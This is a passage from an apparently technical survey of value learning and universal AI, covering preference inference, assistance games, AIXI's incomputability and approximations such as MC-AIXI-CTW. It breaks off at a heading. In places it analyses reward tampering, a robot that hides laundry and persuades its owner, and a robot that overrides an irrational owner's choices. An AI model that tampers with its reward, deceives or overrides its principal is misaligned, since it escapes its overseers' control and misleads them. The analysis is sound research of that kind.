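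A universal agent can still predict people well. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* compares the split with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. But we attribute preferences to a person in order to satisfy those preferences, and accurate predictions don't determine how to satisfy them.

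Looking inside a person's brain might help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand, calling a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but her algorithm would show which one she has, because it uses the cards in the first case and Bob's confidence in the second. But an observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, which is the ontology identification problem again.

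### Which assumptions restore an answer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", claims about people's rewards or rationality that can't be learned from observation. Assuming perfect rationality rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described remains. Assuming noisy rationality also makes it possible to infer how strong people's preferences are. Both assumptions fail when people keep making the same mistake.

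Suppose the owner really prefers sleep to television by 1 unit, but the robot starts out considering it equally likely that she prefers television by 1 unit. If the robot assumes she is noisily rational, each night she watches television multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.7. After ten nights, the robot wrongly favors that hypothesis by about 22,000 to 1.

A model of the particular bias can correct this. Suppose an episode is worth 6 to her, being rested the next day is worth $x$, and she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$. On Wednesday night she watches, so $6 \ge x/2$. But on Monday she accepted the robot's offer to switch the television off on Wednesday night. The episode was then two days away and being rested was three, so $x/4 \ge 6/3$. Together, her choices imply that $x$ is between 8 and 12.

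This answer depends on the assumed discounting. A robot could instead suppose she enjoys accepting offers on Mondays and watching television on Wednesdays. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that infers preferences along with a few specified biases, including short planning horizons and discounting of this kind. These methods work because their designers listed the possible biases in advance.

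### The case from shared biology and human data

Nobody seriously believes that the owner hates television and is perfectly anti-rational. People share bodies, emotions and an evolutionary history, which gives us evidence about what they want beyond the choices they make. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) develops this idea.

One of his examples is a task in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. A robot that considered only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. We see at once that they want more, because we know that children like treats and find it hard not to point at them.

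Sotala suggests that the brain learns which situations lead to reward and attaches good or bad feelings to the concepts that describe them. On his account, these concepts are our values. A value learner could first identify a person's sources of reward, such as food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. It would judge its own plans by her values, so it would reject a plan to rewrite her brain if she would disapprove of it.

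Human data strengthens this case, because people constantly say what they want, what they regret and what they consider a mistake, and they often agree in their judgments of one another. A machine could first learn to predict people without separating their behaviour into a planner and a reward, then learn what "wanting" means from many labelled examples, much as a child learns the word. With enough examples, the choice of prior would matter less.

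The theorem allows all of this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share normative assumptions, since they agree about each other's preferences more than behavior alone could explain. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer preferences. The disagreement is about how far those assumptions hold. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

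Shared biology is a good reason to reject the anti-rational split, but it doesn't determine how a robot should weigh the owner's craving for another episode against her enjoyment of feeling rested the next morning. Sotala notes that "wanting" and "liking" involve distinct processes in the brain, so someone can crave a thing without enjoying it. He gives priority to liking, but calls this a preliminary conjecture based on an intuition about what matters to people, and that intuition is itself a normative assumption.

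### Assistance games

IRL usually has the robot observe a person who acts as though it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The robot should also learn to want the person to have what she wants, rather than to want coffee for itself.

They therefore propose a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game:

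1. Chance draws a starting state $s_0$ and a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ that both players know.
2. The human sees $\theta$. The robot doesn't.
3. In each round, both see the state, act, and observe each other's action.
4. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot.

Because the robot and the human share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden variable. To act optimally, the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$.

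"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates teaching with an office that needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform belief about $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected such an expert would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the expert instead makes one paperclip and one staple, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

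Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a grid on which a human steers a robot and the robot then acts alone. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same path.

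#### When the prior or the human model is wrong

The robot can learn what the human wants only if the common prior includes it. In the office game, every possible $\theta$ makes more stationery better than less, so no demonstration can teach the robot to stop, even if the office already has too much.

The robot also needs the right model of the human. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9, but she makes two staples because the paperclip machine is hard to use. A robot that assumes she is following the game's optimal policy becomes certain that $\theta$ is below 0.45 and makes 90 staples. They are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot's model of the human has the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so an assistance game also depends on a normative assumption.

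The best pair of policies also depends on the assumption that the players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers can't program the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and doesn't require the human to be rational, but the robot's inferences still depend on how it expects her to act.

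A correct model of human irrationality creates a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that maximises an irrational person's reward can gain by overriding her decisions. With the intended split, the household robot might lock the television every night. It would leave the choice to the owner only if $\theta$ also included how much she values deciding for herself, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination.

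### Assistance with $10^{400}$ possible goals

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

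PPO, a standard policy gradient method, barely worked. In most early attempts the assistant placed the wrong block, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next action and the block at each position in the finished house, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

The researchers needed a model of human builders to train against, so they recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Models that only maximised reward predicted these people badly. The best of them had a prediction error (cross entropy) of 6.85 when people built alone, compared with 1.89 for the best imitation model. But the imitation model finished only 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which had an error of 1.98 and finished 75%.

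They then tested three assistants in 1,000 simulated episodes each. One predicted the builder's next action and acted when it was confident, one also imitated an expert human assistant, and one learned through the assistance game.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
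| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions when building with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Some were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a participant broke one or two wrong ones.

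The results are good evidence that assistance games can work even with a huge number of possible goals, but much weaker evidence that a machine could discover what people value. Every possible goal in this game is a house, and the reward always measures progress toward it. Laidlaw and colleagues could also fit their model of human builders to people whose goals they already knew, because they had given each person a plan to follow.

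## What does incomputability take away, and what still applies to real learners?

AssistanceZero runs on ordinary computers, but no computer can run AIXI. Results about AIXI apply to real machines only to the extent that they don't depend on its unlimited computation.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after every history. An environment could then run the same program and give reward 0 as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some prior weight, say one millionth.

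Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, derive a contradiction from this. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behavior, so the value it expects from carrying on falls toward 0. The value it expects from deviating is always at least one millionth, because the environment never makes a wrong prediction and so keeps at least its original weight. AIXI must therefore deviate once the value of carrying on falls below that, so the program doesn't compute AIXI's actions. The proof works for every universal machine.

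### Answers that settle without announcing it

Some incomputable questions still allow useful approximations. One way to approximate whether a program ever halts is to run it, printing "no" until it halts and "yes" from then on. The answer is eventually right and stays right, but someone who has seen "no" for a year can't tell whether it is final.

A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the correct value. The user can stop the program at any time and take its latest answer, but won't know how good that answer is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

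Agents can be ranked by how hard they are to compute, on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. Agents at level $\Delta_1$ are computable, and those at $\Delta_2$ are limit computable. Higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program halts. With one, a program could compute anything at $\Delta_2$ exactly and approximate anything at $\Delta_3$ in the limit. Level $\Delta_4$ requires a stronger oracle.

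The ranking covers three agents. AIMU knows its true environment, which never stops producing percepts. AINU also knows its true environment, which may stop. AIXI knows only the universal mixture. An agent is near-optimal if, after every history, its expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
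| AINU and AIXI, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AINU and AIXI, endless lifetime, every reward counts | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AINU and AIXI, endless lifetime, rewards count only if the history never ends | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

These levels are upper bounds. Exact optimality is harder to compute than near-optimality because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, a program's estimates may put first one ahead and then the other, and the program can never confirm that they are equal. If it only needs an action within 0.01 of the best, it can settle on either. This margin can also shrink toward zero over the agent's life, so an agent that accepts near-optimality gives up little.

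The last row uses Hutter's older definition of value for endless lifetimes. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and then the interaction ends, while action 2 gives 0.1 and then 0 forever. The older definition leaves out any reward in a history that ends, so action 1 has value 0 and action 2 ranks higher. Leike and Hutter's definition counts every reward received, so action 1 ranks higher. Under their definition, near-optimal AIXI is also limit computable. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative. Looking further ahead can then only raise the total, so a program can approach the total from below.

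The bounds do not settle whether exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable under this newer definition. Under the older definition, even near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for at least one universal machine.

Limit computability is still a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act. A program can keep improving its choice of action and will eventually reach a near-optimal one, but no general rule determines when it has calculated for long enough.

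Some computable agent scores almost as well as AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on bad universal priors, construct one by storing AIXI's early actions in a table. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after step 90 make up less than 1% of the maximum total, so a table covering the first 90 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even with two possible percepts, such a table would have about $10^{27}$ entries. The proof shows that the table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

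### A halting oracle is not a utility oracle

AIXI seems to need two kinds of outside help. A halting oracle would answer questions about programs, and an external utility oracle would supply the correct value of what has happened. The first can't replace the second, for the following reasons:

1. AIXI is incomputable because its predictions and plans depend on what programs eventually output.
2. A halting oracle supplies facts about programs and nothing else.
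3. Given a prior and a history, those facts determine how likely each future percept is. They determine how good the future is only if someone has already defined "good".
4. AIXI's equation adds up predicted rewards, and value can't enter it in any other way.

A halting oracle would therefore make it possible to run a near-optimal version of AIXI, but would not specify what it should value. The first two premises follow from the computability results, and the fourth is part of AIXI's definition.

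A utility oracle can't replace a halting oracle. In chess, for example, a short program that detects checkmate can supply perfect rewards, but AIXI is still incomputable. A near-optimal version of AIMU is computable, but it still pursues whatever reward its environment gives.

The two oracles can overlap. Designers might define value as whatever a simulated group of people would agree on after deliberating for as long as they liked. A halting oracle could help work out the result, but the designers would first have to choose the people, the rules of the discussion and the definition itself.

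#### Would enough prediction reveal human values?

One objection to the third premise is that people express their values in what they say and do, so an agent that could predict everything they say and do would already know what they value.

Suppose the cleaning robot has hidden the laundry behind the door and can predict its owner perfectly. It knows that she would call the room tidy from the doorway, untidy after looking behind the door, and tidy again after an hour of persuasion. All three predictions are correct, but they don't determine which answer the robot should treat as her judgment of the room. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior is consistent with opposite accounts of what that person wants.

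The reply is right that good prediction could let a designer define a standard of judgment instead of valuing every possible room. If the standard were "her answer after a full inspection, without any influence from the robot", a good predictor could apply it to many rooms she would never see. But the designer would also have to make that standard the agent's goal. AIXI would use the same predictions only to forecast its reward.

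### Bad priors and the fear of exploring

AIXI with a halting oracle would still depend on the prior it started with. Leike and Hutter build their bad prior by combining an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ with an environment $\nu$ that gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from a policy $\pi$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The two parts predict the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$, so their relative weights never change, and $\nu$ keeps about 99% of the agent's belief. Departing from $\pi$ is then worth at most 0.0099, even if $\xi$ predicts the maximum reward for it. If following $\pi$ is worth 0.3, the agent will keep following it and never find out that another policy is worth 1.

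Prediction alone doesn't have this problem. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. AIXI's actions, however, affect which data it gets. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A bad prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would do better. An agent that cared only about its next reward would predict well, because the threat of later punishment wouldn't deter it.

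Requiring a "natural" universal machine does not easily exclude such priors. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, programs for the original machine need only seven extra bits to run on the bad one. Translating in the other direction takes roughly enough bits to describe $\pi$, the machine and the margin. Designers could require both translations to be short, but that would still allow a prior that keeps the agent to a policy as simple as "do nothing". They would also have to choose the reference machine.

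An external utility oracle wouldn't correct the agent's fear, because the oracle assigns utility only to what has happened. A teacher could make the agent depart from $\pi$ once, and any later reward above 0 would rule out $\nu$. In principle, designers could also use the construction to keep AIXI to a safe policy, but they would need a program for a policy that was both safe and useful, and they could run that program instead.

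Agents that explore more can overcome bad priors. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent eventually performs, on average, nearly as well as possible from the situations it reaches, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

All of this can happen to computable agents too. Any Bayesian agent that plans ahead can have a bad prior of this kind if its designers can weight its hypotheses however they like. One exception is an agent whose planning horizon grows without limit and that only considers environments where it can recover from every mistake.

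### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's incomputability also means that it has no exact hypothesis for an environment that contains AIXI. Simpler agents that try to predict each other have a related problem. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies the other might follow. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second's list, the second can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first's list.

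*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the "grain-of-truth problem", which is to find a large class of environments that includes environments with other agents reasoning about the same class. If the true environment is in the class, a Bayesian agent's predictions of what follows from its own behavior converge to the truth. Earlier work used reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, to solve the problem for agents that are not part of their environment.

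Meulemans and colleagues solve it for agents that are part of the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that generates both its actions and its percepts. The agent therefore has to predict its own behavior, so its choices become evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents that resemble it.

This can change what an agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each receives 0.6, and if both defect, each receives 0.2. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own always expects more from defecting. An agent that gives probability $c$ to its copy making the same choice expects $0.6c$ from cooperating and $0.2c + (1-c)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $c$ is above about 71%.

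Reward works as it does in AIXI, so placing the agent inside the world doesn't determine what it should value. This placement also makes the tampering argument more direct, because the agent's hypotheses can now include the sensor, the memory cell that holds the reward and the program that reads it.

Meulemans and colleagues add that embedding can make bad priors worse. An embedded agent may treat any departure from its usual policy as strong evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. They also prove that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the behavior that is best according to their own beliefs. Their universal predictor relies on its own oracle, so it remains incomputable even though it includes the agent among its hypotheses.

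In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to state precisely the failures that critics attribute to AIXI and to prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant that applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together. This variant is still a reinforcement learner, so the source of its reward remains a separate problem.

### The dispute over AIXI's relevance

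Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and use it to reason formally about systems more capable than people. AIXI's average reward is an upper bound for all agents, but only when the average is taken under AIXI's own prior, so Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

An upper bound also doesn't determine how real systems will approach it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of this would multiply it by $10^{10}$, but a brute-force search could then cover programs only about 33 bits longer, or roughly four characters of text. Real systems have to find good policies in other ways, which may not give them AIXI's goal.

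Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study what they call embedded agency, object to the boundary between AIXI and its environment. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controls. A robot, however, is made of the same material as the world it acts on, and things in that world can damage it, copy it or read its program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't understand that the computer produces its thoughts. AIXI can at least represent the danger, since one of its programs might stop producing percepts when the anvil lands. But another program might continue, and both fit everything the agent has seen. AIXI's choice depends on the programs' prior weights and the rewards they predict, so the anvil problem is partly another case of dependence on the prior.

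Soares imagines a mind reader who will make a bargain only if the agent's program shows that it will keep its promise. AIXI affects the environment only through its output, so it cannot reason about the effects of its own code. An exact AIXI is incomputable and therefore has no code to read. The example applies only to approximations, and the result may depend on how their designers built them. The objection still matters because any machine that people run has code.

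Cole Wyeth accepts many of these criticisms but thinks most are too informal to show exactly when AIXI fails. Proving such failures could reveal what a real agent would need to model or improve itself, much as proofs that a problem is hard can guide the search for algorithms. This is a good reason to study AIXI, though a failure proved for AIXI still has to be checked in any other agent.

AIXI can give a valid upper bound on expected reward and still be a poor model of a robot that might destroy its own computer. Its boundary between agent and environment is especially misleading for questions about reward, because the reward channel in a real machine is a physical part that can break or that the agent can change.

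### Which claims about reward need an incomputable agent?

Most of AIXI's assumptions about reward come from how its designers defined the goal, not from its unlimited computation.

| Assumption or argument | Does it need an incomputable agent? | When it applies to a real learner |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives at every step | No | When someone builds a source that always sends one |
| The agent reads its reward without error | No | When its goal is whatever number arrives |
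| Rewards are bounded | Partly | With finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite expected total, the average stays finite without a shared limit |
| The goal is a discounted sum | No | When designers choose that objective |
| The reward rule is computable | Partly | The rule must be among the learner's own models, which is a stricter condition |
| Reward is the goal by definition | No | When the agent chooses actions by predicting reward |
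| Death counts as a reward of 0 | No, but AIXI gets this from its semimeasure | When an episode can end early and nothing follows |
| A capable agent tampers with its reward | No | When it considers tampering, expects to gain from it and can carry it out |

If the reward rule is computable, AIXI is guaranteed to have a model that contains it. A real learner loses this guarantee because it considers far fewer models. If none of them contains the right rule, more data may only make the learner more confident in a wrong one.

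The tampering argument needs much less than AIXI's full class of hypotheses. An agent with just the display and camera hypotheses can calculate whether covering the lens is worth testing. AIXI always includes the camera hypothesis, but a real learner may never consider it, or may not choose actions by predicting reward. Limited computation therefore makes tampering less certain, but a computable agent that can predict the gain and plan for it has the same incentive as AIXI.

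## Do computable approximations of AIXI learn what to value?

A computable approximation of AIXI has to replace the set of all programs with a manageable set of hypotheses, and the search through every possible future with a planning method that needs less computation. Most approximations keep the sum of rewards, which is easy to compute. They learn to predict reward and to get more of it, but the people who set up the task still decide what to reward. The only exceptions among the agents below are knowledge-seekers, which calculate their own utility but don't learn what anyone else values.

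### AIXItl: the best policy with a proof

AIXItl considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) summarises it as running all of these programs and picking the output with the highest provable lower bound on its value. Suppose one program proposes an action and estimates an expected reward of 0.4, with a proof that its estimates are never too high. Another program gives an estimate of 0.7 without a proof. AIXItl ignores the unproven estimate and takes the first program's action.

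The claims still concern expected reward under the universal prior, so AIXItl replaces an incomputable calculation with proofs about its result. AIXItl receives its reward in the percept, as AIXI does. Running every program is far too slow in practice, since with $l = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ programs to run in each cycle.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: an approximation that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. They named it MC-AIXI-CTW after its planner (Monte Carlo tree search) and its predictor (context-tree weighting).

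#### Predicting with context trees

The agent receives each percept as a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that determines how many recent bits the next prediction depends on. For example, under one tree the prediction might depend only on the last bit if that bit is 1, but on the last two bits if it is 0.

There are 458,330 such trees with a depth of five or less, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting averages over all the trees without listing them. Each node $n$ stands for a particular run of recent bits and counts the 0s and 1s that have followed it. The node then gives the data it has seen the probability

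$$P^n = \tfrac12 P_{\text{KT}}^n + \tfrac12 P^{n0} P^{n1}.$$

The first term covers the case where no earlier bits matter. $P_{\text{KT}}$ comes from a standard estimator, for which the probability that the next bit is 1 after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones is $(b + \tfrac12)/(a + b + 1)$. The second term splits the data according to one more past bit. At the maximum depth, only the estimator remains.

If the bits alternate between 0 and 1, then after eight predictions a tree with no memory has assigned the sequence a probability of about 0.001, and a tree with one bit of memory has assigned it about 0.075. The tree with no memory started with four times as much weight (1/2 against 1/8), so the agent now favors the tree with one bit of memory by 17.5 to 1.

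This procedure assigns a prior weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$ to a tree whose description takes $\Gamma$ bits, much as AIXI weights programs by their length. But a tree of limited depth can represent far less than a program can. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

#### Planning by sampling

AIXI's exact planning would be infeasible even with this simpler predictor. In the Pac-Man task described below, the agent has four actions and its percepts are 24 bits long, so planning four steps ahead involves about $10^{31}$ possible sequences. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples futures from its own predictions and averages their rewards. It uses between 250 and 25,000 samples per decision, depending on the task. It samples promising actions more often, but regularly returns to actions it has rarely tried.

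The short planning horizon weakens AIXI's built-in reason to explore, because the benefits of new knowledge may arrive after the horizon ends. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent sometimes act at random. After 100,000 cycles of Pac-Man, it was still acting at random about 37% of the time.

In Tiger, one of the simpler tasks, the planner did gather information, because doing so raised its expected reward. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. The expected reward for opening a door is −45 without listening, −6.5 after one report, and about 6.7 after two matching reports. Listening until one door has two more reports in its favour than the other earns about 1.08 per cycle. MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned the rules from experience,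 averaged 1.12 in a test of 5,000 cycles.

#### Who wrote the rewards

The experimenters reserved some bits of each percept for the reward, which the agent read as a whole number. In every task, a person had written the rule that determined the reward. The table gives the agent's average reward per cycle and the source of each task, where Veness and colleagues credit one.

| Task | What earns or costs reward | Source of the task | Reward bits | Average reward |
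|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 1 for the goal cell | 1994 paper | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 10 for cheese, −1 per move, −10 for hitting a wall | 1996 paper | 5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 10 for gold, −1 for listening, −100 for the tiger | 1995 paper | 7 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | As Tiger, but 30 for gold, and the agent must stand up first | Variant of Tiger | 8 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 1 for the corner cell | – | 1 | 0.24 |
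| Tic-tac-toe | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move | – | 3 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 2010 paper | 2 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Chips won or lost | 1950 paper | 3 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man | 10 per food pellet, 100 for eating all the food, −1 per move, −10 for hitting a wall, −50 for being caught | Arcade game | 8 | – |

The agent has to learn which rewards are possible. In the cheese maze, five bits encode the reward, so they can represent 32 numbers. The predictor starts by giving all of them some probability, although the maze's reward rule uses only a few. But the agent doesn't have to learn that it should maximise the number in these five bits, because the experimenters built that into the planner.

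They also added a constant to every reward so that none were negative, which changed the cheese maze's rewards from −10, −1 and 10 to 0, 9 and 20. In AIXI, such a shift can change whether the agent prefers to stay alive. It doesn't affect this agent's choices, because the predictor's probabilities sum to one and the agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so every plan gains the same amount.

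#### Results

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two competing algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every test where Veness and colleagues compared them. It came close to optimal play in all the tasks except Pac-Man, where nobody knew the optimum. The experience and computing time it needed ranged from 5,000 cycles and 0.1 seconds per decision in the 1d maze to 50,000 cycles and 12.6 seconds in Extended Tiger. Planning several steps ahead helped in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while seated, then stand, then open a door. A simpler planner that compared first actions and then moved at random averaged −0.97, compared with 3.97 for MC-AIXI-CTW.

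Pac-Man was the largest test, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could not see the map and received only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, though it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues wrote that the main subtlety their Pac-Man agent had not yet learned was to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. But their reward rule lists no points for catching a ghost, so chasing one could help only indirectly, for instance by making the maze safer. They were judging the agent partly by their own idea of good Pac-Man play, which the rewards did not fully convey.

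### Reward-seekers and knowledge-seekers in the same maze

The experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* change the agent's goal while keeping the predictor and planner the same. The agents move around a 10 × 10 grid that contains one dispenser. An agent receives a reward of −1 for moving onto an empty tile and −10 for hitting a wall. On the dispenser, it receives 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle. The dispenser looks like any other tile, so an agent can identify it only by receiving that reward.

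Each agent used one of two hand-built models instead of the universal prior. The location model contains 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be, all with the same prior probability. It already includes the layout of the maze. The tile model starts without the layout and learns about each tile separately. Every agent planned six steps ahead using 600 sampled futures, and the scores are averages over 50 runs.

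The reward-seeking agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles with either model. On a larger 20 × 20 grid with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found the best.

In one run with the tile model, the knowledge-seeker that maximises information gain found the dispenser by about cycle 36. By cycle 172 it had left to explore elsewhere, and by cycle 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze.

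The Shannon and square agents, which prefer improbable percepts, behaved differently with the location model. Once they found the dispenser, they stayed there, as the reward-seeker did, because it was the only remaining source of uncertainty in the maze. It gave reward with probability 0.75, which yields an average of about 0.81 bits of surprise per cycle. If it had always given reward, the reward-seeker would have had more reason to stay, but these agents would have had none.

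A knowledge-seeking agent treats the reward number as another observation. It still needs this number to find the dispenser, but it prefers a reward of 100 to one of −1 only if it learns more from the 100 or the 100 is less probable.

The designers still have to set a scale for the planner, which divides utilities by the range between their lowest and highest possible values. A reward-seeker receives these limits from its environment at the start. For the information-gain agent with the location model, the upper limit is the uncertainty in the prior, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 equally likely tiles. Because a percept can be arbitrarily improbable, the Shannon agent's utility has no general upper limit, and the designers have to choose one.

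### Self-AIXI: predicting its own choices

Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps a mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, with which it predicts its own behavior. It then takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes $a$ after history $h$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

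Suppose room A has a button that gives a reward of 1, and room B gives a reward of 0.5 immediately. AIXI calculates that it would press the button, so it values room A at 1. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to pressing the button, it values room A at 0.4 and chooses room B. Each visit to room A would correct this estimate, because Self-AIXI would press the button once there, but it might never visit.

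In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They add a small chance of a random action in every cycle, which would sometimes take the agent to room A. They prove that, with this change, Self-AIXI eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value if its mixtures include the true environment and its own policy.

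Self-AIXI remains incomputable if it uses the universal mixture. It removes the search over plans, but it still predicts the reward in its percepts.

### AIQI: predicting returns without a world model

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also does without a model of the environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each available action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward over the next $H$ steps is

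$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

AIQI rounds this return down to one of $M$ levels:

$$z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M}.$$

For example, if the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the return is $0.5 \times 1.25 = 0.625$. With ten levels, AIQI records it as 0.6.

AIQI learns each return only after $H$ steps, when all the rewards have arrived. It therefore uses $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$. Each predictor inserts a return into the history only every $N$ steps, so every return it needs is already known. Each is a Bayesian mixture of rules for predicting returns. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks one at random.

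#### The guarantee

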